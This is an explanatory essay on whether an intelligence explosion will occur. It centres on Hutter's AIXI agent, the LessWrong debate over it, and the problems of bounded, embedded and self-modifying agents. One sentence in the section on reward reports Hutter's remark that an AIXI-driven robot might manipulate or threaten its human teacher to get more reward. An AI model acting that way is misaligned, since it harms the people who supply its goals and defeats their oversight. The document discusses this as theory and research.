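# Will an intelligence explosion occur? The argument that optimal agents are easy to define but hard to fit into the world and to make safely self-modifying

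## The claim and the argument built on it

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, each round making the next faster or larger, until they far exceed human ability. People have argued since the 1960s about whether one will occur. One strand of the debate starts from theoretical computer science, where a single equation can define an agent that, with no limit on computing time, maximises expected reward in any environment a computer program could simulate. Some writers infer that the theory of intelligence is simple, and that the remaining work is to fit such an agent into finite computers, inside the universe it acts on, and to let it rewrite itself without losing its goals. Both believers in an intelligence explosion and sceptics have used this inference.

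### Good's thesis

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines would be better designers still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, which would make the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He declined to guess about the later machines, since other machines would design them on principles of their own.

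Recursive self-improvement drives this process. An AI improves itself or its successors, and each gain helps produce further gains. Most technical progress lacks this loop. Doubling the speed of a chip that runs a payroll only makes the payroll finish sooner, whereas doubling the speed of a chip that runs an AI chip designer makes the next chip arrive sooner.

Good wrote "unquestionably" without addressing how much further improvement each improvement produces. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment and explains it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, each neutron gives rise to an average of k new neutrons, and the reaction sustains its own growth if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi drew out a control rod until k reached 1.0006.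 The neutron level then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. It doubled so slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offers the reactor as a simple case for thinking about the idea and says he is not arguing by analogy.

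Three scenarios come out of it, each with its own argument:

- In the "fizzle", k is below 1. Many search problems demand exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that puts an amount of work *w* into itself gets back something like log *w*, and on reinvesting that, log(*w* + log *w*). With *w* at a million, the first round returns about 13.8 and the second adds roughly 0.00001.
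- In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy, which is full of clever agents reinvesting their discoveries, has grown roughly exponentially for decades, and any one AI would be a small addition to it.
- In the "explosion", k is well above 1. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence did not become exponentially harder to reach. And humans have never been able to spend the proceeds of their inventions on larger or faster brains, which an AI could do.

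Yudkowsky also separates the thesis from forecasts of a general economic speed-up. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled an economy in which firms can copy software emulations of human brains as freely as they buy computers, and found that it would double in size roughly every few months. But nobody in the model is smarter than a human or designs anything that is.

### The exchange under "Siren worlds"

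The view that intelligence has a simple theory rests mainly on the work of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. An optimal agent here chooses the action with the highest expected utility or reward, with no limit on computation. Hutter's version, AIXI, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can describe, and chooses actions by their expected reward across all of them. Hutter (2012) calls it a "sound and complete mathematical model for a super intelligent agent" in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

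A blunt statement of what follows from AIXI appeared in 2014 in the comments on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a post by Stuart Armstrong on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. In the post, Armstrong warns against picking the best-looking of all possible futures, because the search would turn up worlds that appeal to a human inspector but hide something terrible. But the commenters went on to argue about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation that published Yudkowsky's paper, and whether its warnings about AI had any technical basis.

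One commenter, a computer scientist who had checked MIRI's claims against the research literature, thought that most of the profession misunderstood intelligence. In the commenter's view, most computer scientists believe it is so complicated that neuroscience will need decades to explain it. The commenter considered this reasonable for anyone who had only seen human brains, which are a mess. But people who knew Hutter's work, the commenter said, knew that the theory was quite simple and that "the hard part is fitting it inside realizable, finite computers". When others objected to the word "intelligence", the commenter claimed instead that an algorithm that optimises across all domains is simple, given unlimited computing power. Programmers had already written an approximation of AIXI, available to download, that samples possible futures at random instead of considering them all. The commenter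 called it a functional, though inefficient and subhuman, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and suggested that a planet's worth of computing power would make it superhuman.

Some of the objections were about what the simple algorithm leaves out. One critic said that with truly unlimited computing, one can try every possible solution and finish in an instant, which is simple but not very meaningful. The critic also asked where the goal comes from, since reducing a state of the world to a single number for how good it is does not look simple at all. The reply was that AIXI does not need that conversion, because it receives the reward as one more input from a human operator and learns what brings the reward about. The critic objected that this assigns one of the really hard parts to somebody else.

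Another critic replied that the claim is a tautology. Any X is Y plus the difference between X and Y, so we learn nothing about AGI from being told that it is AIXI plus whatever separates AIXI from a usable machine. The critic agreed that breaking a problem into parts is a good method, but said it isn't when one of the parts amounts to the whole problem.

The critic illustrated this with a parody, a program that "solves" the resurrection of everyone who ever died. It loops through every possible brain, represented as a program, and runs each one for long enough, so the dead would be somewhere among them. The code is a few lines long and lacks only the computing power to run it. A crank could download it and announce that raising the dead only required further engineering. The critic said that the AIXI program contains the same kind of loop, over sequences of actions instead of brains, and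 that people write such loops when they have no idea how to produce what they want.

The parody is a little unfair to AIXI. A loop over all brains has no way to tell the right brain from the others, whereas AIXI's definition includes a rule for ranking environments by how likely they are and actions by how much reward they earn. A defender in the thread argued that Hutter's work turns the vague problem of general intelligence into the problem of predicting sequences, where researchers can measure progress by how well a program compresses data. A measurable target is more useful than a tautology, but the critics didn't think it was much more useful. One of them answered that any mathematical machinery able to evaluate the formula would have to be vastly cleverer than a human before the agent running on it became as clever as a chimpanzee.

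### The argument in five premises

The comment about finite computers covers only part of the difficulty. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and an imaginary defender of Hutter's agent, argues that Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction, fails as a foundation for AI "not because it's an uncomputable idealization, but because it's Cartesian". AIXI stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through inputs and outputs, much as Descartes's mind stood apart from the body. However much computing power it had, any real approximation of AIXI would be a physical object. Its surroundings would affect it in ways that never pass through its inputs, and it would affect them, and itself, in ways it never chose.

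Nate Soares, then a researcher at MIRI, connected this to the intelligence explosion in the same year as the LessWrong quarrel. Soares argued that an agent undergoing an explosion must be able to acquire new computing resources, change its own architecture dramatically, and keep its goals stable throughout, though whether it needs all three abilities is open to dispute. AIXI can't be used to study any of them, because it is defined to assume that it will remain AIXI. Soares did not consider this a fault in Hutter's work, which had another purpose, and agreed that a physical approximation of AIXI would be extraordinarily powerful. But Soares argued that building better approximations of AIXI would not be the whole science of AGI, and supported this with a small game that such an approximation cannot win, because winning requires rewriting its own program.

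Put together, these claims make an argument with five premises.

1. An optimal agent is easy to define.
2. Fitting it into finite computation is hard. A real agent is a bounded agent, with finite time and memory for each decision, and AIXI's calculation never ends.
3. Making it part of the world it models is hard. A real agent is an embedded agent, a physical part of its environment and smaller than it.
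4. Making it modify itself stably is hard. It has to change its own code, or build a successor to replace it, while the goals it pursues stay the same.
5. An intelligence explosion needs the problems in premises 2, 3 and 4 solved.

Soares's requirements fall mostly under premises 3 and 4. Changing architecture while keeping the same goals is stable self-modification. Acquiring computers depends on more than resources, because an agent has a reason to acquire them only if it understands that it runs on computers and that more of them would let it think better. A dualistic agent cannot understand this.

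### Two conclusions from the same premises

The optimist starts with premise 1. If the goal is already defined, only engineering remains, and engineers tend to solve such problems eventually. The commenter who praised Hutter's theory compared the situation with quantum mechanics, which led to everyday devices less than a century after its discovery. Researchers would work out how much computing power an agent needs to learn and plan well, and one day somebody would run a better-than-human agent on a large but ordinary server farm. An explosion then takes one more step, which comes from Good. The agent joins the engineers, and together they solve the remaining problems faster and faster.

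One can accept the rest of the argument without that last step. The commenter who made the case for engineering did not commit to it, and excluded Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion when endorsing MIRI's claims. The commenter described an alternative, credited to Hutter, in which an optimal agent grows more intelligent in proportion to the computing power it can obtain. Such an agent might become very powerful by acquiring hardware, but it could not improve its design, which would already be optimal.

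A sceptic can reply that if an explosion requires solving the problems in premises 2 to 4, and those problems make up nearly all the work of building an intelligent machine, then premise 1 hardly brings an explosion any closer. One critic in the thread pointed to a specific unsolved problem. An AI must at some point cope with an environment more complex than itself by modelling it at several levels of detail, and the critic said in 2014 that nobody had any clue how to achieve this. On this view, progress would come slowly, through a succession of technologies, without a moment when a finished theory turns into a runaway machine.

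The premises alone imply only that if an intelligence explosion occurs, people or machines will have solved three hard problems. Neither conclusion follows without a further assumption. Optimists assume that people or AI systems will solve these problems, and that solutions will come quickly once AI systems do the work, while sceptics assume that such problems stay hard whoever works on them. Most of the disagreement is about these assumptions, which both sides tend to leave unstated. Someone could also reject premise 5 and expect an explosion from systems that never solved the problems.

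### What "easy" and "hard" mean

"Easy" has at least three meanings here, and the argument changes with each.

Premise 1 is most plausible if "easy" means short to state. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár point out that general-purpose learning algorithms fit easily in 100 lines of Python, and take this as a sign that AI design has at least some intelligible structure.

A thing can also be cheap to run, which is a different matter. In the same passage Salamon and colleagues describe a procedure of Hutter's that finds and executes a nearly optimal algorithm for any problem in a given class. Its running time stays within a factor of 5 of the best provable bound, plus a constant that is too large for any practical use. The program is short and nobody can afford to run it. A critic on LessWrong did a similar sum for an agent that chooses among all possible essays of 1,000 letters. With 26 letters and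 a space there are 27 to the power of 1,000 of them, a number of more than 1,400 digits. The two senses can come apart in the other direction as well. A giant table that lists the right response to every possible input would take little calculation to use and would be absurdly long to write out. (A commenter offered such tables as another example of something simple that few people would call intelligent. The idea of the table is simple, at any rate.)

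The third sense of "easy" is quick to discover, meaning that finding the thing takes little research. It depends only loosely on the other two. A short program may be hard to find, and a program that needs too much computation today may become practical without any new idea as chips get cheaper. Forecasts of this kind of difficulty are also the least reliable. The commenter who thought the theory simple still expected years or decades of work before an agent could compose an essay, and language models were writing passable ones within about six years.

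The argument can shift between two senses of "simple". If the theory is simple, it is simple in the sense that its definition is short. The claim that only engineering remains is a forecast about research time, which a short definition doesn't support. A sceptic can make the reverse mistake by inferring, from the enormous amount of computation AIXI would need, that a more efficient way to be intelligent must take a very long time to find. Human brains run on a modest amount of energy, so a more efficient way exists, but we can't infer from this how long it will take to find one that engineers can build.

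"Hard" also means different things in different premises. In premise 2, the agent is already defined, and the difficulty is how much computation it needs. In premises 3 and 4, Soares thought the definition itself was missing. One could connect AIXI's output to its own source code, but the result would no longer be AIXI, so the theorems about AIXI would not apply to it, and it might no longer even have a model of its environment. Faster chips will not solve a problem that remains unsolved even with unlimited computing power, so some people at MIRI preferred to begin with idealised agents. Their opponents replied that the best AI systems of the day were not cut-down versions of AIXI or of any other infinite agent, so a solution for the idealised agent might not work for the machines people build.

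## Optimal agents with unlimited computation

Unlimited computing power would make some problems trivial. For example, a program could play perfect chess by following every possible game to its end. Driving a car would still be hard, as Hutter (2007) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, because chess has rules and a definition of winning, and nobody has written down the equivalent for driving. AIXI is Hutter's attempt to provide such a definition for every problem at once. It is mostly ordinary decision theory, with an unusual rule for what the agent should expect before it has seen anything.

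### Expected utility and planning

An agent that maximises expected utility assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. For each action, it multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and adds up the results. Then it takes the action with the largest total. A bet that gives a utility of 10 with probability 0.3, and 0 otherwise, has an expected utility of 3, so the agent would prefer a certain utility of 4.

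In each cycle *k* of Hutter's setting, the agent produces an action, and then the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. A policy specifies an action for every possible history of actions and percepts, and its utility is the total reward over a lifetime of *m* cycles. Without the reward, the agent and environment would have symmetric roles, since each would be a machine that reads what the other writes. Hutter added the reward because people will be part of the agent's environment and will want to dictate what counts as good.

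Suppose first that the agent knows the environment, meaning the probability μ of each percept after each history and action. It can then find the best policy by working backwards from the end of its life:

$$V(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,r(e)+V(hae)\,\bigr]$$

Here *h* is the history so far, *a* an action, *e* a percept and *r(e)* the reward in it. *V(h)* is the most reward the agent can expect from that point on, and it is zero after the last cycle. The agent chooses its actions but not its percepts, so it takes a maximum over actions and an average over percepts. These operations must alternate in time order because each action may depend on earlier percepts. Computer scientists call this simple procedure expectimax. With two actions and two percepts, each cycle multiplies the number of branches by four, so looking ten cycles ahead means following about a million branches.

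Hutter says this is unremarkable, since knowing μ removes the real difficulty. Many learning algorithms estimate μ from earlier visits to the same situation. Hutter had in mind an agent that handles something like video images, exchanging about 65,000 bits per cycle over a lifetime of about four billion cycles. A single cycle has 2 to the power of 65,536 possible exchanges, so the exact same situation will hardly ever recur. The agent therefore needs to generalise from what it has seen to what it hasn't.

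### The Solomonoff prior

An agent that doesn't know μ can keep a list of hypotheses about it, each with a weight. Under Bayes' rule, the agent updates the weights by multiplying each one by the probability that its hypothesis assigned to the latest percept, then rescaling them. But the rule doesn't determine the initial weights.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the participants in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where AI began as a field, proposed in 1964 to take them from the lengths of programs. Fix a universal Turing machine *U*, an idealised computer that can run any program, and call it the reference machine. Now feed it coin flips. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability that a sequence begins with *x* is the total weight of the programs whose output begins that way:

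$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The formula combines Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence with Occam's preference for simple ones. The Kolmogorov complexity of *x*, written *K(x)*, is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. A string of a million ones has a very low complexity, while a string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because no program can do much better than listing the flips.

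Prediction with these weights works well. Suppose that a program of *K* bits generates a sequence, and that a predictor always bets on whichever next bit has more weight. Each wrong bet eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less, and it can't fall below 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, because the program that generates the sequence is never eliminated. So the predictor is wrong at most *K* times, however long the sequence is. Solomonoff proved a corresponding result for random sources, which is that the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones if a program can compute the true ones.

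The choice of reference machine hardly matters. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs once it has read an interpreter of some fixed length, so changing the machine adds a constant to *K* and to the limit on mistakes. Hutter thinks it is fair to say that sequence prediction has a universal solution, if we ignore the computation required.

### The AIXI equation

AIXI uses Solomonoff's weights in place of the unknown μ. The programs now represent whole environments, which take the agent's actions as input and print percepts. In the simplest version, which Hutter fits on one line, AIXI's action in cycle *k* is

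$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\bigl[r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from right to left.

- $q$ is a program that describes a possible environment, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight.
- $U(q,a_1..a_m)$ is the string of percepts that the reference machine $U$ prints when it runs $q$ on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$.
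- The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that print one particular string of observations and rewards, $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The part of this string before cycle $k$ has already happened, so a program that gets any of it wrong drops out. AIXI has no other learning procedure.
- $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ is the total reward from the current cycle $k$ to $m$, the last cycle of the agent's life.
- The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs are the expectimax procedure, and $\arg\max$ picks out the action that achieves the maximum.

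A random environment is equivalent to a weighted mixture of deterministic ones, so it needs no separate treatment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI even more briefly, as the optimal policy in the mixture of all the environments it considers.

For example, suppose only two programs fit the history so far, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to sum to 1. Action A gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while action B gives 0.3 in the first and 1 in the second.

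| | First environment (3 bits) | Second environment (5 bits) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Action A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Action B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.44 |

AIXI takes A. If it then observes something the 3-bit program could not have printed, it rules out that program and gives all the weight to the second environment. A is now worth 0 and B is worth 1, so AIXI switches to B.

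The order of the operations starts to matter when two cycles are left instead of one. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance would choose A twice and expect 1.6. AIXI can wait for the first reward, which reveals its environment. It starts with A, repeats A if the reward is 1, and changes to B if the reward is 0, for an expected total of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. The extra 0.2 is the value of being able to react. Under the equation, AIXI has a reason to explore without a special term for curiosity. Information is valuable to AIXI exactly when it could lead to a better action later.

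### What the theorems establish

No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, calls this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. An agent made for one particular environment may well do better there. The theorem also nearly restates AIXI's definition, since the equation picks whatever maximises this average. Hutter compares this to a standard problem about slot machines with unknown odds. Statisticians assume that all odds are equally likely, calculate the play with the highest expected winnings, and generally accept the answer as optimal.

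Shane Legg and Hutter used the same average to define intelligence. Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version gives a policy π the score

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}$$

where ν runs over the computable environments, *w*<sub>ν</sub> is the weight of each, and *V* is the reward that π can expect in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI has the highest possible score on this Legg-Hutter measure. Nothing scores exactly 0 or 1, because the environments include a heaven that always pays 1 and a hell that always pays 0, whatever the agent does.

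*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that computable policies can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. If later rewards count for less, the first *k* actions determine nearly the whole score if *k* is large enough, so a table of what AIXI would do in its first *k* cycles is almost as intelligent as AIXI. The proof is a bit disappointing because this is the giant lookup table again, with no method for filling it in.

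Mathematicians have proved parts of a stronger claim, that AIXI does well in whichever environment it is in. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it actually takes. For some restricted classes of environments, such as those where an agent can always recover from its mistakes, a version of AIXI that considers only that class eventually performs as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start.

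Hutter gives two examples of why the general result is out of reach. In the first, the agent's opening move sends it to heaven or to hell for good, and there are two versions of the environment with the moves swapped. Whatever the agent does, it loses everything in one of them. The second works like a combination lock, where only one action out of *N* gives a reward. An agent may fail *N* − 1 times before finding it. Since the combination takes only about log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits to describe, the number of mistakes can grow like 2<sup>*K*</sup> for an environment of complexity *K*, whereas a predictor makes at most *K*. At a complexity of 20 bits, that is about a million mistakes instead of 20. No agent could avoid these losses, so they don't count against AIXI in particular. But because of them, Hutter could say only that he expected universal optimality to be true, after trying several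 ways to make it precise.

### The choice of reference machine

In 2007 Hutter regarded the reference machine as an unimportant detail. Leike and Hutter found that it can decide everything the agent does.

In the toy case, changing the machine can change the agent's first action. On a different machine the first environment might need 5 bits and the second 3, which swaps their weights. A is then worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.86, so the agent starts with the opposite action. A predictor would recover from a poor start because it receives the same data whatever it predicts. An agent may not recover, because its data depend on its actions and it may never take the one that would correct it.

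Leike and Hutter prove a formal version of this using what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, however foolish, they construct an environment that behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program. While the agent follows the policy, the environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture, so no evidence can count against it. The agent will deviate only if the policy's expected reward drops below some threshold ε, and the designer of the machine can make ε as small as they like. In a game of guessing bits, AIXI can get stuck with a policy that guesses right a third of the time, when flipping a coin would be right half the time.

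They also describe an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles and two possible actions. The prior comes from a machine on which every program begins with *m* bits that scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all the ways of scrambling, every action has the same expected result, so every policy is optimal for AIXI, including acting at random. The machine is contrived, since even its shortest program must have more than *m* bits.

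These results also undermine the measure of intelligence. An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses another machine, and an agent that does nothing scores very close to the maximum on at least one machine.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival does better than a policy in some environment, there must be a first point where the two act differently. Some computable environment leads up to that point and then gives a reward of 1 forever for the policy's action and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't do at least as well in all of them. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't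 distinguish AIXI from an agent that always takes the same action. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality property that is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of universal Turing machine, and that it is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

Nobody has a good definition of a natural machine, so requiring one doesn't solve the problem. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, and found that the ranking doesn't converge. Another idea is to allow only machines that need a short interpreter to run the programs of some trusted machine. The dogmatic machine passes that test easily, since its interpreter needs only about 10 bits when ε is one thousandth. Also requiring the trusted machine to need only a short interpreter to run the other machine's programs excludes complicated dogmas but not simple ones. Both tests still require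 someone to choose the trusted machine.

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI and is another author of the DeepMind report, accepts the theorem but doesn't think it is much of an obstacle. In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth argues that no prior can represent perfect ignorance. A concept can be simple in one language and complicated in another, so the choice of machine encodes some knowledge. An agent whose prior leads it to expect hell if it disobeys is reasonable not to check. It also keeps learning to predict correctly along the path it follows, so people can correct its misconceptions by giving it a suitable history of interactions before they let it act for itself. A commenter on *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a LessWrong discussion of the theorem, suggested a similar "pure learning" phase, in which an operator would override the agent's controls and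 make it try things until it no longer feared hell.

Wyeth's reply seems right about rationality. The theorem also concerns machines designed to fail, and it doesn't show that an ordinary programming language would produce a dogmatic agent. But the reply makes the definition less complete. If the prior encodes knowledge, somebody has to put in the right knowledge or supply the right training history, and the equation doesn't specify either. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate predictor on it, which takes much more than writing a one-line definition.

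### Exploration and its dangers

Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's trouble with bad priors to a lack of exploration, and several researchers have designed agents that explore more. One uses Thompson sampling, which means it picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then picks again. Another, BayesExp, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, which shrinks over time.

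Such agents can be asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any computable environment the gap between their expected reward and the best achievable from their current position shrinks to zero. The strong version requires this of the gap itself, and the weak version only of its average over time. AIXI has neither property in general. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers had conjectured that AIXI was strongly asymptotically optimal, that the conjecture fails for bad priors, and that adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, helps.

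However, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent with a guarantee of this kind will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever.

The proof relies on possibilities the agent can't rule out. Suppose it has tried some dangerous action 50 times and never been rewarded for it. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st attempt. An agent that has to do well in every computable environment can't ignore this one, so it has to try again, and the same argument applies after each further failure. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 0.7%, and it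 keeps falling towards zero with more attempts. One author recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough up would make him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

An agent can escape destruction only if it eventually stops having recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, though they concede that the word wouldn't suit a chess program, which has no way to destroy itself. A person or an autopilot could reach this state only by losing most of their other abilities. The theorem sets no time limit for any of this, so an agent might do a great deal of useful work first. Asymptotic optimality is also a strange goal. An agent in an inescapable trap meets it perfectly, because even the best policy could do no better from there.

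AIXI avoids this fate because it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% probability that this moment never comes. If rewards lose 10% of their value at each step, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries the action again, possibly stopping just before the rewards begin. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, and so does Wyeth.

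They also propose an alternative called Mentee, an agent that never explores by itself. It occasionally hands control to a mentor, who might be a human, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and hardly ever needs to defer. This guarantee is much weaker than optimality, and it depends on having a mentor who won't do anything disastrous. No agent seems able to learn everything worth knowing about every environment and also reliably survive.

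### The reward and the horizon

As the LessWrong dispute showed, AIXI's goal comes from whoever controls its reward input. Hutter imagined a robot with AIXI for a brain and a human teacher who gives it rewards. He wrote that the robot might manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more rewards.

An optimal agent can also be defined for goals other than reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drops rewards from the environment and replaces their sum with a utility function that assigns a number to a whole history of actions and observations. The main condition that guarantees an optimal policy exists is that this function is continuous. Roughly, this means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility.

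An example of Hutter's shows what can go wrong without such a condition. Suppose an agent can take *l* days of holiday after working for √*l* days in a row, and only holidays bring reward. If it lives for 110 days, it should work for 10 days and rest for 100. If it lives forever and doesn't discount the future, working one more day before the holiday always looks better, so it works forever and gets nothing. So someone has to specify a finite lifetime or a discount rate. In 2007, Hutter considered this the only significant arbitrary choice in the theory. He suggested, among other options, letting the agent's planning horizon grow with its age, since people of age *k* rarely seem to plan more than about *k* years ahead.

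Wyeth says that AIXI uses rewards because of when Hutter devised it, not because they are essential, and that choosing a utility function that matches human values is roughly the whole problem of AI alignment. AIXI doesn't solve that problem, but it does separate it from the problem of how to pursue a given goal. A commenter on Wyeth's post wasn't convinced that this helps. The commenter argued that an AI should ask what people, as they are now, would want it to do at this moment, and that dividing this question into rewards for particular times doesn't help answer it.

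The separation is still useful because the same equation works for any goal that meets the conditions, however hard the goal was to write down.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

No program can compute AIXI's actions in general. The last sum in the equation covers every program that prints the percepts so far, and completing it requires knowing whether a program that has printed nothing yet will ever print something. This is a version of the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

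Logicians rank problems by how uncomputable they are, in levels called the arithmetical hierarchy. On the lowest level, a program can find the answer and stop. One level up are the limit-computable problems, for which a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody watching can tell when it has settled. Solving problems on the next level takes an imaginary device that answers halting questions even about machines that already contain a device for answering halting questions.

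Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable. If we run all programs side by side and add the weight of each when it prints the right output, the estimates will converge. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as limit computable too, but in a second paper, *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that it isn't on the usual definition.

They give two reasons. First, when two actions have exactly the same value, the agent can take either, but establishing that they are tied is difficult because better estimates can keep changing which one appears better. Second, for agents with an infinite horizon, the usual formula for the value of a policy effectively assumes that the agent survives forever, which no finite amount of checking can confirm.

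Leike and Hutter remedied both problems by defining the value step by step instead of all at once, and by accepting any policy within a small margin ε of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable. They also proved that the exact agent under the new definition is uncomputable and no higher than the third level, but these bounds do not determine its exact level. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, adds a version of BayesExp that is limit computable and asymptotically optimal in the weak sense.

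Leike and Hutter required any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable, because an ordinary computer can't even approach anything on a higher level. This is a low standard for practical purposes, since the guesses might take longer than the age of the universe to become any good. Their results also show that if the environment is computable and the agent knows it, an ordinary program can find a policy within ε of the best. So planning is possible, though it takes a lot of computation, and AIXI is uncomputable because it has to learn from the set of all programs.

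Computable relatives of AIXI exist, such as Hutter's AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. But theorems about AIXI don't automatically apply to them, and as another commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out, results for an approximation have to be proved separately. Approximations also don't fix a limitation of AIXI itself. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so none of its hypotheses describes a world with AIXI in it.

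### Which sense of "easy" survives

The definition is still short even with a named programming language and a discount rate added to Hutter's equation. However, nobody knows how long a definition of what people want would be. Premise 1 is therefore true if "easy" means easy to define, at least for an agent whose goal and prior someone else has specified, but it is false if "easy" means easy to run, since no finite amount of computing power would be enough.

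The history gives only weak evidence about whether optimal agents were quick to discover. Richard Bellman published the equations for planning in 1957 and Solomonoff published the prior in 1964, but Hutter didn't combine them into AIXI until 2000. The combination looks obvious in retrospect, and few people were looking for it. The time it took to find the definition is also weak evidence of how long it takes to find a practical method. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but doesn't explain how to build one, and they add that recent progress in AI has mostly not come from the theory.

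## Fitting the agent into finite computation

AIXI can't run on any computer, so anyone who wants to use it has to replace it with something that needs only finite computation. Premise 2 is that this is hard. It concerns only the amount of computation needed, so for now we can still assume that the agent is outside its environment and never has to change its own code. Researchers who tried to keep AIXI's guarantees produced algorithms that need too much computation to run in practice, while those who gave up the guarantees made much more progress.

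### Running every short program

The most direct replacement is AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per decision. Hutter first tried applying these limits to the programs that describe environments, leaving the rest of the equation unchanged. The resulting agent would play chess at least as well as any program that searches the game tree by brute force in time *t*. But it would take 2<sup>*l*</sup> times as long, and brute-force search plays chess very poorly within a reasonable time limit.

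AIXItl therefore compares whole agents. Each candidate is a program that reads the history and outputs an action and a rating, which estimates the reward the program would earn from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest rating. A useless program could win by always giving itself an enormous rating, so Hutter admits a program only if a formal proof shows that its ratings never exceed its true expected reward under Solomonoff's weights.

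1. Before the first decision, AIXItl writes out every string of a certain length, checks which ones are valid proofs of this kind, and keeps the programs they refer to if these have at most *l* bits.
2. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs for *t* steps each. A program that doesn't finish in time gets a rating of zero.
3. It performs the action with the highest rating, receives the next percept, and returns to step 2.

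Hutter proves that no admissible program within the same limits can give a higher rating than the one AIXItl acts on. So if a program of *l* bits can behave intelligently in *t* steps, and a short enough proof supports its ratings, AIXItl will do as well, as measured by these ratings.

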